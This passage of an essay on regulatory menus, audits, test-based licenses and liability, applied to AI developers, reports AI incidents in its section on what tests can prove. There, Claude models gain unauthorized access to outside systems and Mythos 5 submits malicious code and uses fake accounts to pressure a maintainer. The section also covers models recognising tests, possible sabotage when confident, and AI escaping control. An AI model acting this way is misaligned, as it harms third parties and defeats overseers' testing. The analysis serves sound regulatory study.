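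Once the baseline is public, the matrix still rewards an accurate choice, and a company can no longer gain by trying to influence the baseline. But the regulator learns the company's expectations too late to use them in that review. A regulator could avoid both this delay and attempts to influence the baseline by completing its own estimate before it opens the companies' forecasts and keeping that estimate secret until every company has submitted a forecast.

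Ofgem's scheme had a different timing problem, because electricity distributors submitted their forecasts before Ofgem published the exact payments for each option. Ofgem then lowered its estimate of efficient costs, partly because it expected larger savings from new technology. Under the original terms, every company still going through the menu would have faced an upfront penalty. Ofgem relaxed the terms so that some companies would receive a reward instead, which cut the combined upfront penalty from about £290 million to £3 million.

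British Gas, which pays these companies to deliver electricity to its customers, appealed. It pointed out that the companies had already submitted their forecasts, so the change could not improve them, and warned that companies would expect similar leniency next time. Ofgem replied that it would lose credibility if no company received a reward, because companies had expected the best among them to earn one. The Competition and Markets Authority allowed Ofgem to make an adjustment but found this one too generous, and added £78 million to the penalties.

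Ofgem had improved every option by the same amount, so an accurate forecast remained the best choice for each company. But a company preparing its next forecast would have to consider how Ofgem might change the payments after receiving the forecasts.

### Rewards for a good plan

Water companies told Anglian that they cared much more about another part of the 2014 review, Ofwat's grading of their business plans. Ofwat promised benefits for the best plans, including an earlier decision and less scrutiny, and sent weak plans back for more work. Five of the 12 managers rated the strength of the incentive to get the top grade or avoid the bottom one at 5 out of 5, five rated it 4 and two rated it 3.

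This question differed from the one about the menu, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is large. The companies did not know exactly how Ofwat would judge the plans or how much money was at stake. Some were more worried about the embarrassment of a low grade than attracted by a high one. Before Ofwat announced the results, six companies gave up part of the price increases they were entitled to and two others brought forward price cuts. Anglian believes they did this at least partly to improve their grades.

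The effect might not last. Many companies were disappointed that Ofwat's estimate of their costs largely decided the grades, and that the financial reward for the top grade turned out to be small. Anglian doubted that companies would try as hard again unless Ofwat published its criteria and the size of the reward beforehand.

Ofgem offered a similar reward, called fast-tracking, in which it settled early with companies that submitted especially good plans. The one electricity distribution group fast-tracked in RIIO submitted forecasts 1% above its expected spending, compared with 14% for the others. Ofgem had selected this group for the quality of its plan, so the difference does not prove that the reward made its forecasts more accurate.

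The reward probably put pressure on the group's rivals. They had to revise their plans after Ofgem had seen the winning one, and in Ofgem's final comparison the winner ranked only fifth out of six groups for efficiency. Ofgem thought the benefits to customers had probably outweighed the cost. The group received £173 million upfront, and CEPA put its total gain at about £510 million, twice what Ofgem had expected. Ofgem considered fast-tracking unsuitable for transmission, where there were few companies and they were hard to compare.

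These grades depend on officials' judgment, and award fees at the Pentagon showed how easily such judgments become generous.

Ofwat abandoned its menu for the 2019 review and adopted a scheme that rewards low forecasts. A company that forecasts 90% of the baseline keeps 60% of any savings, while one that forecasts 110% keeps 40%. Companies that forecast more than the baseline also bear more of any overspending. CEPA pointed out that this encourages companies to forecast low costs whatever they expect to spend. If the baseline is 100, a company that knows it will spend 110 loses 6 if it forecasts 110 but only 5 if it forecasts 80. Ofwat hoped that company boards would refuse to approve unrealistic plans, and that companies would not want to be seen overspending.

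### The American telephone options

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, offered a simpler menu in its 1990 price-cap order. A local company's prices could rise each year by the rate of inflation minus a fixed percentage for expected gains in productivity. The company could choose 3.3% or 4.3% as that percentage. If it chose 3.3%, it kept all its profit up to a 12.25% return on its capital, half of any profit between 12.25% and 16.25%, and nothing above that. If it chose 4.3%, both limits were one percentage point higher.

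Suppose a company has $1 billion in yearly revenue and $2 billion in capital. The larger price reduction costs it $10 million in the first year, or half a percentage point of return. If it would otherwise earn 12%, the higher limits don't help it, and it would lose $10 million by choosing the larger reduction. If it would otherwise earn 16%, it keeps 14.125% with the smaller reduction and 14.375% with the larger one, so it gains $5 million by choosing the larger one. Companies that expect a return above 13.25% choose the larger reduction.

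The choice therefore mattered much more than in Ofwat's menu. The FCC also offered the same terms to the whole industry, so it did not need a forecast or a separate baseline for each company, and no company could improve its terms by exaggerating its costs. But the FCC learned much less, because a company's choice would not show whether it expected high profits because it was efficient or because its region was growing quickly.

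In 1995 the FCC added an option to the menu that let companies keep all their profits if they accepted a 5.3% reduction. In 1997 it replaced the options with a single 6.5% reduction for every company. A company that expected such a change would have had a reason to avoid the demanding options earlier, a problem known as the ratchet effect.

### Setting the terms for AI developers

An AI regulator could apply the British method by, for example, asking each developer to forecast how many serious flaws outside testers will find in its next model. Suppose the regulator's own baseline is 20. A developer that also forecasts 20 gets benefits worth $1 million for each flaw below 20 and pays $1 million for each flaw above it. For each flaw a developer forecasts above 20, the regulator reduces this rate by $80,000 and adjusts an upfront payment so that developers still do best by forecasting accurately.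 A developer that expects 20 flaws but forecasts 30 would expect to end up $4 million worse off than if it had forecast 20.

Whether $4 million is enough depends on what the developer gains from the exaggeration. A high forecast might protect its managers from criticism if the tests go badly, or make its next model look like an improvement. If these benefits are worth $6 million, the developer will exaggerate even though the regulator's formula is correct. The regulator should estimate them before it sets the payments, and explain the payments simply enough that the managers preparing the forecast know what a false one would cost. Since the penalty grows with the square of the error, an honest developer that is wrong by two flaws loses only $160,000.

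The regulator should first publish the payments, complete its own estimate and lodge it with an independent body. Each developer would then submit one forecast without knowing the estimate. If developers could revise their forecasts after seeing it, they could argue for a different baseline. The regulator should also decide in advance what it will do if every developer owes a penalty. Otherwise it would have to devise a response after receiving the forecasts, as Ofgem did.

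Setting the baseline is likely to be the hardest part. If the regulator raised its estimate from 20 to 24 after reading the forecast of 30, the developer would gain about $640,000 by exaggerating. There are only a few frontier developers and their models differ, so comparing them may work no better than it did for transmission companies. A better source would be outside testers' results on each developer's earlier models, adjusted for how much more capable the new one is. The regulator has little to compare a forecast with when no such record exists, as with a new ability. It could limit the payments to flaws that testers already know how to find and set fixed safety duties for the rest.

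## Checking the choice with audits and tests

British regulators could compare each company's forecast with its accounts a few years later. A safety regulator often has to pay someone to find out whether a developer's claim is true, and the answer may still be uncertain. But even occasional, imperfect checks make some menus work that would otherwise fail. Suppose the option meant for safe developers costs any developer $40 million a year less than the strict option. If nobody checks, safe and risky developers will both pick it.

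### Auditing a few claims at random

Suppose an audit costs the regulator $4 million and always exposes a false claim of safety. A risky developer caught lying gives up the $40 million it gained by lying and pays a fine of $160 million, so being caught costs it $200 million. Lying therefore gains it nothing on average once the regulator audits one claim in five. Auditing at that rate costs the regulator an average of $800,000 per claim and deters lying as well as auditing everyone would.

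The regulator does not need to check developers that choose the strict option, because no safe developer would gain by posing as a risky one. Robert Townsend reached a similar conclusion in 1979 about a lender who has to pay to see a borrower's profits. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects the books only if the borrower says it cannot pay.

Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits generally work better than audits that are certain to happen, and that people found honest in an audit should be rewarded. In the example, the regulator could charge $8 million to every developer that claims to be safe and pay $50 million to each one that an audit clears. If it audits 16% of claims, honest developers get their money back on average, and a liar still gains nothing.

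Audits make mistakes. If an audit exposes only 80% of false claims, the regulator has to audit one claim in four. If audits also wrongly condemn 2% of the honest developers they examine, each honest developer expects to lose $1 million a year. Raising the fine to $360 million would let the regulator halve the number of audits without changing this expected loss. But each wrongly condemned developer would lose $400 million instead of $200 million, which might deter a cautious safe developer from choosing the option.

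### Evidence that only some developers can produce

A developer may also be able to prove part of what it says. In 1986 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied agents that can tell some lies but not others, and showed that the revelation principle can fail in such cases. Suppose three developers have good, fair and poor safeguards. The fair developer can pass as good by presenting its paperwork well, and the poor one can pass as fair in the same way, but the poor one cannot pass as good. The regulator wants to give fast release only to the good and fair developers.

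If the regulator offers fast release to any developer with fair safeguards, a developer with poor safeguards will claim to have fair ones. If it demands proof of good safeguards instead, a developer with fair safeguards will exaggerate in its paperwork and qualify, but one with poor safeguards can't exaggerate enough to pass. This rule works only because the developer with fair safeguards exaggerates, and no rule that keeps everyone honest could achieve the same result. A regulator that knows roughly how much developers can exaggerate their results should therefore set its standard higher than the level it wants.

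When developers can prove their claims, it also matters less whether a regulator can commit itself in advance. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman showed in 2019 that, in a class of problems where agents hold such evidence, a regulator that cannot commit does as well as one that can.

To punish a broken promise, the regulator needs evidence that a developer keeping the promise could not have produced. In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) distinguish the cost of preparing to collect such evidence, which includes defining each duty precisely, from the cost of producing it later. They find that even a small cost of preparation makes it best to offer a limited number of options. As options get closer together, the gain from adding another shrinks faster than the cost of distinguishing it from its neighbors. Even a large cost of producing evidence later does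 not, on its own, make it best to limit the number of options.

For AI, the work of defining a "serious flaw" precisely enough to prove one would therefore be a reason to keep the menu short, but expensive audits alone would not. Corrao and colleagues also find that their upper limit on the number of options does not depend on how much is at stake, so a regulator should not assume that catastrophic risks require more options.

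### Making a developer bet on its own test

A regulator can make the developer pay for the check and let it profit only if the result is good. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, illustrate this with a drug company that knows whether its drug works. A trial costs $10 million, and the regulator approves 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million on a trial, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million, so it applies. If companies then ran the same trial on 20 useless drugs for every one that works, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

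The regulator could make the test stricter, but it may not know how much each company stands to earn. Bates and colleagues propose that it instead offer a menu of licenses, each of which caps the company's profit according to the trial result. A company with a bad product cannot expect to profit if each cap averages no more than the cost of the trial. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 when the product is bad, so each cap has to be an e-value multiplied by the cost of the trial.

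For AI, the menu might have two licenses, each with a testing fee of $10 million.

| License | Chance that a risky model passes | Chance that a sound model passes | Most the developer may earn after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 5% | 80% | $200 million |
| Strict test | 0.5% | 50% | $2 billion |

A developer that knows its model is risky can at best break even with either license, and a slightly higher fee would make it lose money. A developer with a sound model that could earn $300 million expects a profit of $150 million from the standard test and $140 million from the strict one, so it chooses the standard test. If it could earn $1 billion, it would choose the strict test and expect a profit of $490 million. The regulator therefore also learns whether the developer expects to earn more than about $320 million.

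This menu deters companies from submitting bad products, even if the regulator doesn't know how common bad products are. Companies that dislike risk are even less likely to submit a bad product, but some of them won't submit good products either. The fee also has to rise with revenue. If passing the standard test let a developer earn $10 billion, the fee would have to be $500 million.

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) also let the company choose the size of its trial. In their model, a company that applies despite knowing its product is worse than those already on the market runs the smallest trial allowed, because a larger one would cost more and reduce its chance of passing by luck. A regulator should therefore set a minimum size and be wary of developers that ask for the minimum. Hossain and colleagues also count the loss of good products that companies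 never submit because the test is too strict, which a regulator's record of approvals does not show.

### Letting the developer choose its test

Developers may not know whether their own models are safe, but they usually have some idea of the odds. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows how a choice among tests can reveal those odds. Suppose a safe model passes a strict test 60% of the time and a lenient one 90% of the time, while an unsafe model passes the strict test 1% of the time and the lenient one 10% of the time. Passing either test is worth $100 million.

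| | Developer that sees a 10% chance its model is unsafe | Developer that sees a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the strict test | 54.1% | 30.5% |
| Chance of passing the lenient test | 82% | 50% |
| Value of switching to the lenient test | $27.9 million | $19.5 million |

If the lenient test costs $24 million more than the strict one, the confident developer pays for the lenient test and the doubtful one takes the strict test. If both are right about their odds, fewer than 2% of each developer's passing models will be unsafe. That figure would have been 10% for the doubtful developer if it had taken the lenient test. If the regulator had given everyone the strict test, it would have turned away 40% of the confident developer's safe models instead of 10%.

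On a graph of expected profit against the developer's doubt, each option is a straight line that falls as doubt rises. The developer picks whichever line is highest at its own level of doubt, so its expected profit follows the top edge of the lines. This edge is a convex curve, which here means that it never gets steeper as doubt rises. Shi and colleagues prove that every menu that separates developers by their beliefs corresponds to a convex, falling curve, and that the regulator can build such a menu from any curve of this kind that stays above zero.

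They also find that the regulator can learn these beliefs at almost no extra cost compared with offering everyone a single contract. The confident developer's reward is mostly a better chance of approval, which costs the regulator nothing if the developer is right. But to keep the extra cost tiny, the regulator has to make the curve almost straight, and a developer then loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong option. The water companies' response to Ofwat's menu suggests that managers would give such a choice little attention.

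The regulator also loses some control when the market sets the value of approval. A more lenient test then appeals more to confident developers only if it helps safe models more than unsafe ones, and past a certain level of leniency it no longer does. In one of Shi and colleagues' numerical examples, the menu could separate only companies that thought their product had at least a 33% chance of being ineffective.

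Both kinds of menu depend on accurate estimates of pass rates. If an unsafe model actually passed the lenient test 60% of the time, switching to that test would be worth $44.5 million to the doubtful developer and $32.9 million to the confident one. Both would pay the extra $24 million, and the regulator would learn nothing from their choices.

### Letting the developer decide when to stop

AI companies test continuously, so a developer may be able to stop when its results look best. A model with a 5% chance of passing any single test has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent attempts. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) works out which rewards still deter bad products when the company decides when to stop. If the company collects a single reward at the end, the average reward for a bad product must be no larger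 than the entry fee, whatever stopping rule the company uses.

A running score is one way to meet this condition. Suppose an unsafe model handles 90% of test tasks correctly and a safe one 99%. The score starts at 1, rises by 10% after each success and falls by 90% after each failure. For an unsafe model, the expected gains and losses cancel out, so its chance of ever reaching a score of 10 is at most one in 10, and of ever reaching 100, at most one in 100.

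The regulator can use these limits to plan a gradual release. With an entry fee of $10 million, it could allow $40 million in sales when the score first reaches 10, which takes 25 successes in a row, and another $600 million when it reaches 100. An unsafe model would earn on average at most $4 million from the first stage and $6 million from the second, which together are no more than the fee.

In this version, the developer keeps what it has earned even if the score later falls sharply. This may be unavoidable for AI, since a regulator can stop further sales but cannot undo past harm. The calculation also assumes that the product doesn't change. If the developer retrains its model halfway through, the old score may be a poor measure of the new version, and the regulator would have to decide whether to start again.

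### Rules that no license can enforce

Some safety rules do not fit this approach. Singh and colleagues study a regulator that offers licenses for an entry fee and wants to deter every provider that breaks a rule while keeping every provider that complies. They prove that this is possible only if the failing test records, meaning the long-run patterns of providers' results, form a closed, convex set, which statisticians call a credal set. The set is convex if any mixture of failing records also fails, and closed if a record exactly on the edge of failing counts as a failure.

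Suppose a rule requires an AI service to answer more than 80% of medical questions correctly in English, and more than 80% in Spanish. One model scores 95% in English and 70% in Spanish, and another scores the reverse. Both fail. A provider that sends each question to one of them at random scores 82.5% in both languages and passes, although neither model has improved.

The regulator cannot use licenses to stop this without also turning away a provider it wants to keep. A license pays according to test results, so the mixture's expected earnings are the average of the two models' expected earnings. If every license loses money for both models, every license also loses money for the mixture. But a provider with a single model that scores 82.5% in both languages has the same record as the mixture, so it would lose money too.

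Either requirement would be enforceable alone, because a mixture of two models that fail in Spanish also fails in Spanish. Combining them in a checklist undermines enforcement, because a provider can fail a checklist in several ways, and a mixture of models that fail in different ways may pass. Singh and colleagues warn that many real requirements have this problem, including rules about a system's accuracy for the group it serves worst.

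A regulator could instead ban every record that a mixture of failing models could produce. In this example, the two scores would have to average more than 90%, so a provider that scored 89% in both languages would be excluded despite meeting the original rule. Or the regulator could require only that the average exceed 80%, but this would admit the model that scores 70% in Spanish.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in three small experiments. The first simulated a regulator with three forbidden patterns of results. When the regulator checked for each pattern separately, a provider that mixed all three got a profitable license. Checking for mixtures as well deterred that provider. The second experiment used photographs of birds in which most water birds appeared against water. A model that relied on the background never earned back its entry fee of 15, while a model trained to cope with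 unusual backgrounds reached the maximum license value of 250. In the third, which simulated a fairness rule, the licenses deterred unfair providers but also some borderline ones, because the licenses relied on a biased score.

The theorem applies to regulators that see only a service's results. A regulator that can examine each underlying model could apply the checklist to each one, and so would not be fooled by the mixture. This would matter most for dangerous abilities, where a good average does not make up for sending some requests to a model with weak safeguards.

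### Who pays the auditor

All these menus depend on the tester reporting what it finds. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether auditors did this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting factories there had needed a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and could lose their license for a false report, and the regulator could close a factory that broke pollution limits.

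Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost up to about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. When independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For these factories:

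- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a few weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

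Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining it. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest cut the most. The regulator usually kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the dirtiest factories had the most to lose from an accurate report.

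This is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen and paid, but the experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the factories received them all together. Non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus itself helped. The changes probably also depended on each other. Without repeat checks, higher pay might only have made false reports more profitable, and repeat checks would have been less effective if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor.

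An AI regulator could copy most of this design by collecting fees from developers, assigning testers itself and having a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. But there are far fewer frontier developers than factories, so testers and developers would meet repeatedly, which makes collusion easier. Repeat checks also show only whether a tester reported its measurements correctly. In Gujarat the measurements were reasonably good, since a sample of waste water contains the pollution the regulator cares about.

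### What AI tests can prove

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it, but it cannot as easily prove that an ability is missing or that the model will behave well later. What testers can find also depends on what they are allowed to see. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. It found the fourth later, in transcripts that it had missed and was gathering to share with METR. Outsiders who could only send questions to the finished models could not have found any of these cases.

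Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. The company was looking for something that had left clear traces, such as web addresses. A regulator trying to measure rare misbehavior before release has a harder job. Suppose one developer's model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses and another's once in a million. In 1,000 realistic tests, the worse model has less than a 10% chance of failing at least once. The regulator would need about 9,200 tests to have a 60% chance of seeing it fail, the detection rate assumed in Example B.

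Those tests would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaves as it normally would. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that models could tell test scenarios from records of real use when asked to. If the worse model recognized four in ten of the tests that would have exposed it and behaved well in them, the detection rate would fall from 60% to about 42%. That is just below the 43% at which the menu in Example B stops separating developers.

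The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran into these problems in July 2026, when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access and some safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though no real-world harm resulted. The exercise was meant to measure skill, and the institute learned of the misconduct because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

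The institute then recreated the exercise in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A regulator therefore cannot dismiss bad behavior in a test just because the model's reasoning described the situation as a simulation, and cannot rely on a model's correct answers about right and wrong as evidence of what it will do. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

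Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the models were better trained or had recognized the test. Either explanation would produce the same clean result, so the result can't be used to choose between them. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research when it tested three earlier Anthropic models, but it cautioned that its tests might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

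Even a clear failure may reveal more about a model than about its developer's type. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models, and they could find the failure in Anthropic's model because it was available for testing. If a regulator treated the incident as proof that Anthropic was unusually careless, other developers would learn to keep testers out. To compare developers' safety competence, the regulator would have to give their models the same tests under the same conditions and look at how quickly each company found and fixed the cause of any failure.

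The regulator could find out how good its testers are by planting problems for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a principal secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. For AI, a developer could train several copies of a model, some with a hidden flaw that only the regulator and a few engineers know about. If testers found 12 of 20 such flaws, the regulator could estimate a detection rate of 60% and use it to set fines and fees. The true rate for natural flaws could be lower, since engineers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have imagined.

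## When risk cannot be verified or harm cannot be paid for

Even well-paid testers will miss some dangers, and nobody yet knows how to test for others. A regulator could instead tie rewards and penalties to what happens later. Michael Riordan and David Sappington showed in *Optimal Contracts with Public Ex Post Information* (1988) that later events can take the place of verification. If everyone can observe an event that is more likely for one type of company than for another, a contract can use it to make lying unprofitable without costing an honest company anything on average.

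Suppose, as in Example A, that the safe developer has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm each year, the risky one has a 2% chance, and claiming to be safe saves either developer $40 million a year. The regulator pays any developer that makes the claim $2.1 million after each year without serious harm, and collects $2.1 billion from it if serious harm occurs. The safe developer breaks even on these payments on average, because it is 999 times as likely to receive the small sum as to owe the large one. The risky developer loses about $40 million a year on average, which cancels its gain from lying. The regulator achieves this without testing either developer or leaving the safe one any information rent.

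This works only if the developer can pay $2.1 billion after a disaster. If disasters were 100 times rarer at both developers, the payment would have to be $210 billion. The sums are so large because a year without a disaster is almost equally likely at both developers.

### What ten quiet years reveal

Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be safe or risky, and then sees ten years pass without a serious harm. A safe developer had a 99.0% chance of such a record and a risky one had an 81.7% chance. The observer should now put the probability that the developer is safe at

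99.0 / (99.0 + 81.7) = 55%

After ten years without a disaster, the observer's confidence that the developer is safe has risen from 50% to 55%. Reaching 95% would take about 153 such years in total. A disaster in the first year would make the observer 95% sure that the developer is risky, because a disaster is 20 times as likely at a risky developer as at a safe one.

Real records would be even less useful, because ten years without an incident would cover several generations of a developer's models. The safety of the early ones might be little evidence that the latest is safe.

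### Developers that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages for harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that such a company takes too little care, because it treats any harm larger than its assets as equal to them. It also takes part in dangerous activities too often, and has little reason to buy insurance against damages it would never pay.

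The table reworks Examples A and B for developers that can pay at most $1 billion of a $10 billion harm. All costs are yearly averages.

| Option | Cost to the safe developer | Cost to the risky developer |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, if the developer can pay in full | $30 million | $220 million |
| Liability, if it can pay $1 billion | $21 million | $40 million |
| Oversight (Example A) | $100 million | $100 million |
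| Audit (Example B) | $15 million | $305 million |

In Example A, the risky developer chose oversight because full liability would have cost it $220 million. Now liability costs it only $40 million, so it imitates the safe developer, and the regulator leaves it unsupervised. The risky developer will choose oversight only if it can pay more than $4 billion. At $4 billion, liability costs it $80 million (2% of $4 billion) plus the $20 million it spends on compliance, which equals the $100 million cost of oversight.

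The regulator could still separate the two developers by charging a fee for the liability option. A yearly fee of $70 million would raise the option's cost to $110 million for the risky developer and $91 million for the safe one. But the safe developer would pay more than four times as much as before. The regulator would also have to set the fee between $60 million and $79 million, with far less room for error than when both developers could pay in full.

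Example B holds up better because a developer with $1 billion can pay the $500 million fine for hiding a risk. The safe developer still chooses the audit and the risky one still chooses liability, and they would do so even with only $30 million each. The safe developer now has less reason to choose the audit, though. With $1 billion, it gains only $6 million from that choice, down from $15 million, and it would switch to liability if the auditor raised false alarms more than 3.2% of the time.

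However, the risky developer in Example B now expects to pay only $20 million of the $200 million of harm it causes in an average year. A safeguard that halved its risk would prevent $100 million of harm a year, but the developer would pay at most $10 million for it. The menu still reveals which developer is risky, but it no longer gives that developer much reason to become safer.

Trout (2025) mentions an effect in the other direction in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* If a company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims, so precautions effectively cost it slightly less than their price. For a developer with a 2% chance of bankruptcy, a dollar of precautions effectively costs 98 cents. This discount is far too small to make up for the missing $180 million.

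### Which developers could pay

Trout asked which AI companies could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, roughly the most insurance any company can buy. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Their annual revenues in 2025 were around $100 million or less, and their main assets were software and staff, which lose much of their value when a company fails. Anthropic and OpenAI fell in between, because they might have been able to raise the money if the disaster had not scared investors away. These figures date from mid-2025, and Trout expected the startups' finances to change quickly, for better or worse.

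A large company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by moving dangerous work into a small subsidiary. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A regulator should therefore check how much the company signing up for an option could pay, and require its parent to guarantee the rest.

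Trout concludes that competition and overconfidence are more serious problems in the industry than inability to pay. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. This may be right for harms of $20 billion, but regulators also worry about much larger ones. If a disaster killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, which no AI company could pay.

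A harm of that size can make a menu misleading even when it separates the two types. Suppose the developers in Example A could each pay at most $50 billion of a $10 trillion harm. Liability would cost the safe developer $70 million a year and the risky one about $1 billion, so they would still choose different options. But the regulator would treat the first developer as safe and leave it unsupervised, even though it would cause an average of $10 billion of harm a year and expect to pay $50 million of it.

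### Bonds, investors and near misses

One remedy is a bond, which is money that a developer deposits before releasing a model and loses if the model causes harm. Suppose the developers in Example A have no other assets that victims could reach, and each must post a $3 billion bond to choose liability. If raising the money and leaving it idle costs 2% a year, liability costs the safe developer $83 million and the risky one $140 million. The safe developer again chooses liability and the risky one oversight, but most of the safe developer's cost comes from the idle money. At 5% a year, liability would cost the safe developer $173 million, and it would choose oversight instead.

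The law could also make investors pay what the company cannot. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should cover the harms their companies cause to outsiders, in proportion to their shares. In Example A, if a risky developer had $1 billion and its investors had to cover another $4 billion, it would face an average cost of $120 million, enough to make it choose oversight. Investors would then have a reason to ask about safety before investing. But they cannot observe a developer's type any better than the regulator can, and some would avoid paying by holding their shares through companies with no other assets.

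Without such a law, victims may receive little even when a developer has a wealthy investor. Trout considers xAI less likely to be judgment-proof partly because Elon Musk backs it, but under ordinary company law Musk could let it go bankrupt and keep the rest of his fortune.

As a third remedy, Weil proposes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer serious side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries and for the risk that a similar system might have caused far worse harm.

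Suppose there are ten near misses for every disaster, so that the risky developer has a 20% chance of a near miss each year and the safe developer a 1% chance. If courts charge $900 million for each near miss, the risky developer expects to pay $180 million a year for near misses and $20 million for disasters. The total equals the full $200 million of expected harm, even though the developer can never pay more than $1 billion at once. The safe developer expects to pay $10 million in total, so Example A works again.

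The regulator would also learn much more from near misses than from disasters. With the same figures, an observer who starts out 50% confident that the developer is safe would be 89% confident after ten years without a near miss.

The remedy depends on near misses being common. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but that with only ten, the damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks. AI may give few warnings because, as Weil points out, a system that understood its situation could serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape their control. A developer that expects to pay $900 million for a near miss also has a strong reason to settle quietly with the victims or to avoid finding out what went wrong. Weil accepts that if warnings are rare, governments may need to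 approve AI systems before release, as they do drugs.

### When insurers can tell the difference

Compulsory insurance turns a payment that a developer could never make into a premium that it must pay every year. If an insurer could tell the developers in Example A apart, it would charge the safe one about $10 million a year for $10 billion of coverage and the risky one about $200 million. They would then make the same choices as if they could pay for the harm in full. The insurer would not need to measure the risk precisely, because the developers would choose different options as long as the safe one's premium was below $80 million and the risky one's was above it.

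An insurer that cannot tell safe developers from risky ones has the same problem as the regulator. If it expects equal numbers of both and charges each $105 million, liability costs each developer $125 million in total, and both choose oversight. If it charges $10 million to attract only the safe developer, the risky one buys the policy too. Compulsory insurance therefore helps a menu only if insurers learn something the regulator does not know.

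Trout reviewed when insurers help prevent losses. Insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than the rest. Specialized insurers and customer-owned mutuals have the best record of preventing losses. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, keeps nuclear engineers on staff, inspects power plants and bases each plant's premium partly on the results. An insurer with little competition also has more reason to pay for safety research, because rivals cannot use the results to win its customers.

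Car insurance offers some evidence on menus. In an American study that Trout cites, drivers could let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and once monitored they became 30% safer still. But car insurers can check whether the behavior they monitor predicts losses because they see many accidents, whereas an insurer of AI catastrophes would have almost no losses to learn from.

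Insurers have sometimes made things worse. Some cyber insurers helped clients hire lawyers who kept damaging information about security failures hidden, which reduced the clients' liability without making anyone safer. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have increased that pollution, while insurance for large spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. Insurers also failed to foresee the September 11 attacks and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, although governments and markets did no better. Harms that appear slowly are especially hard to insure. People who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed.

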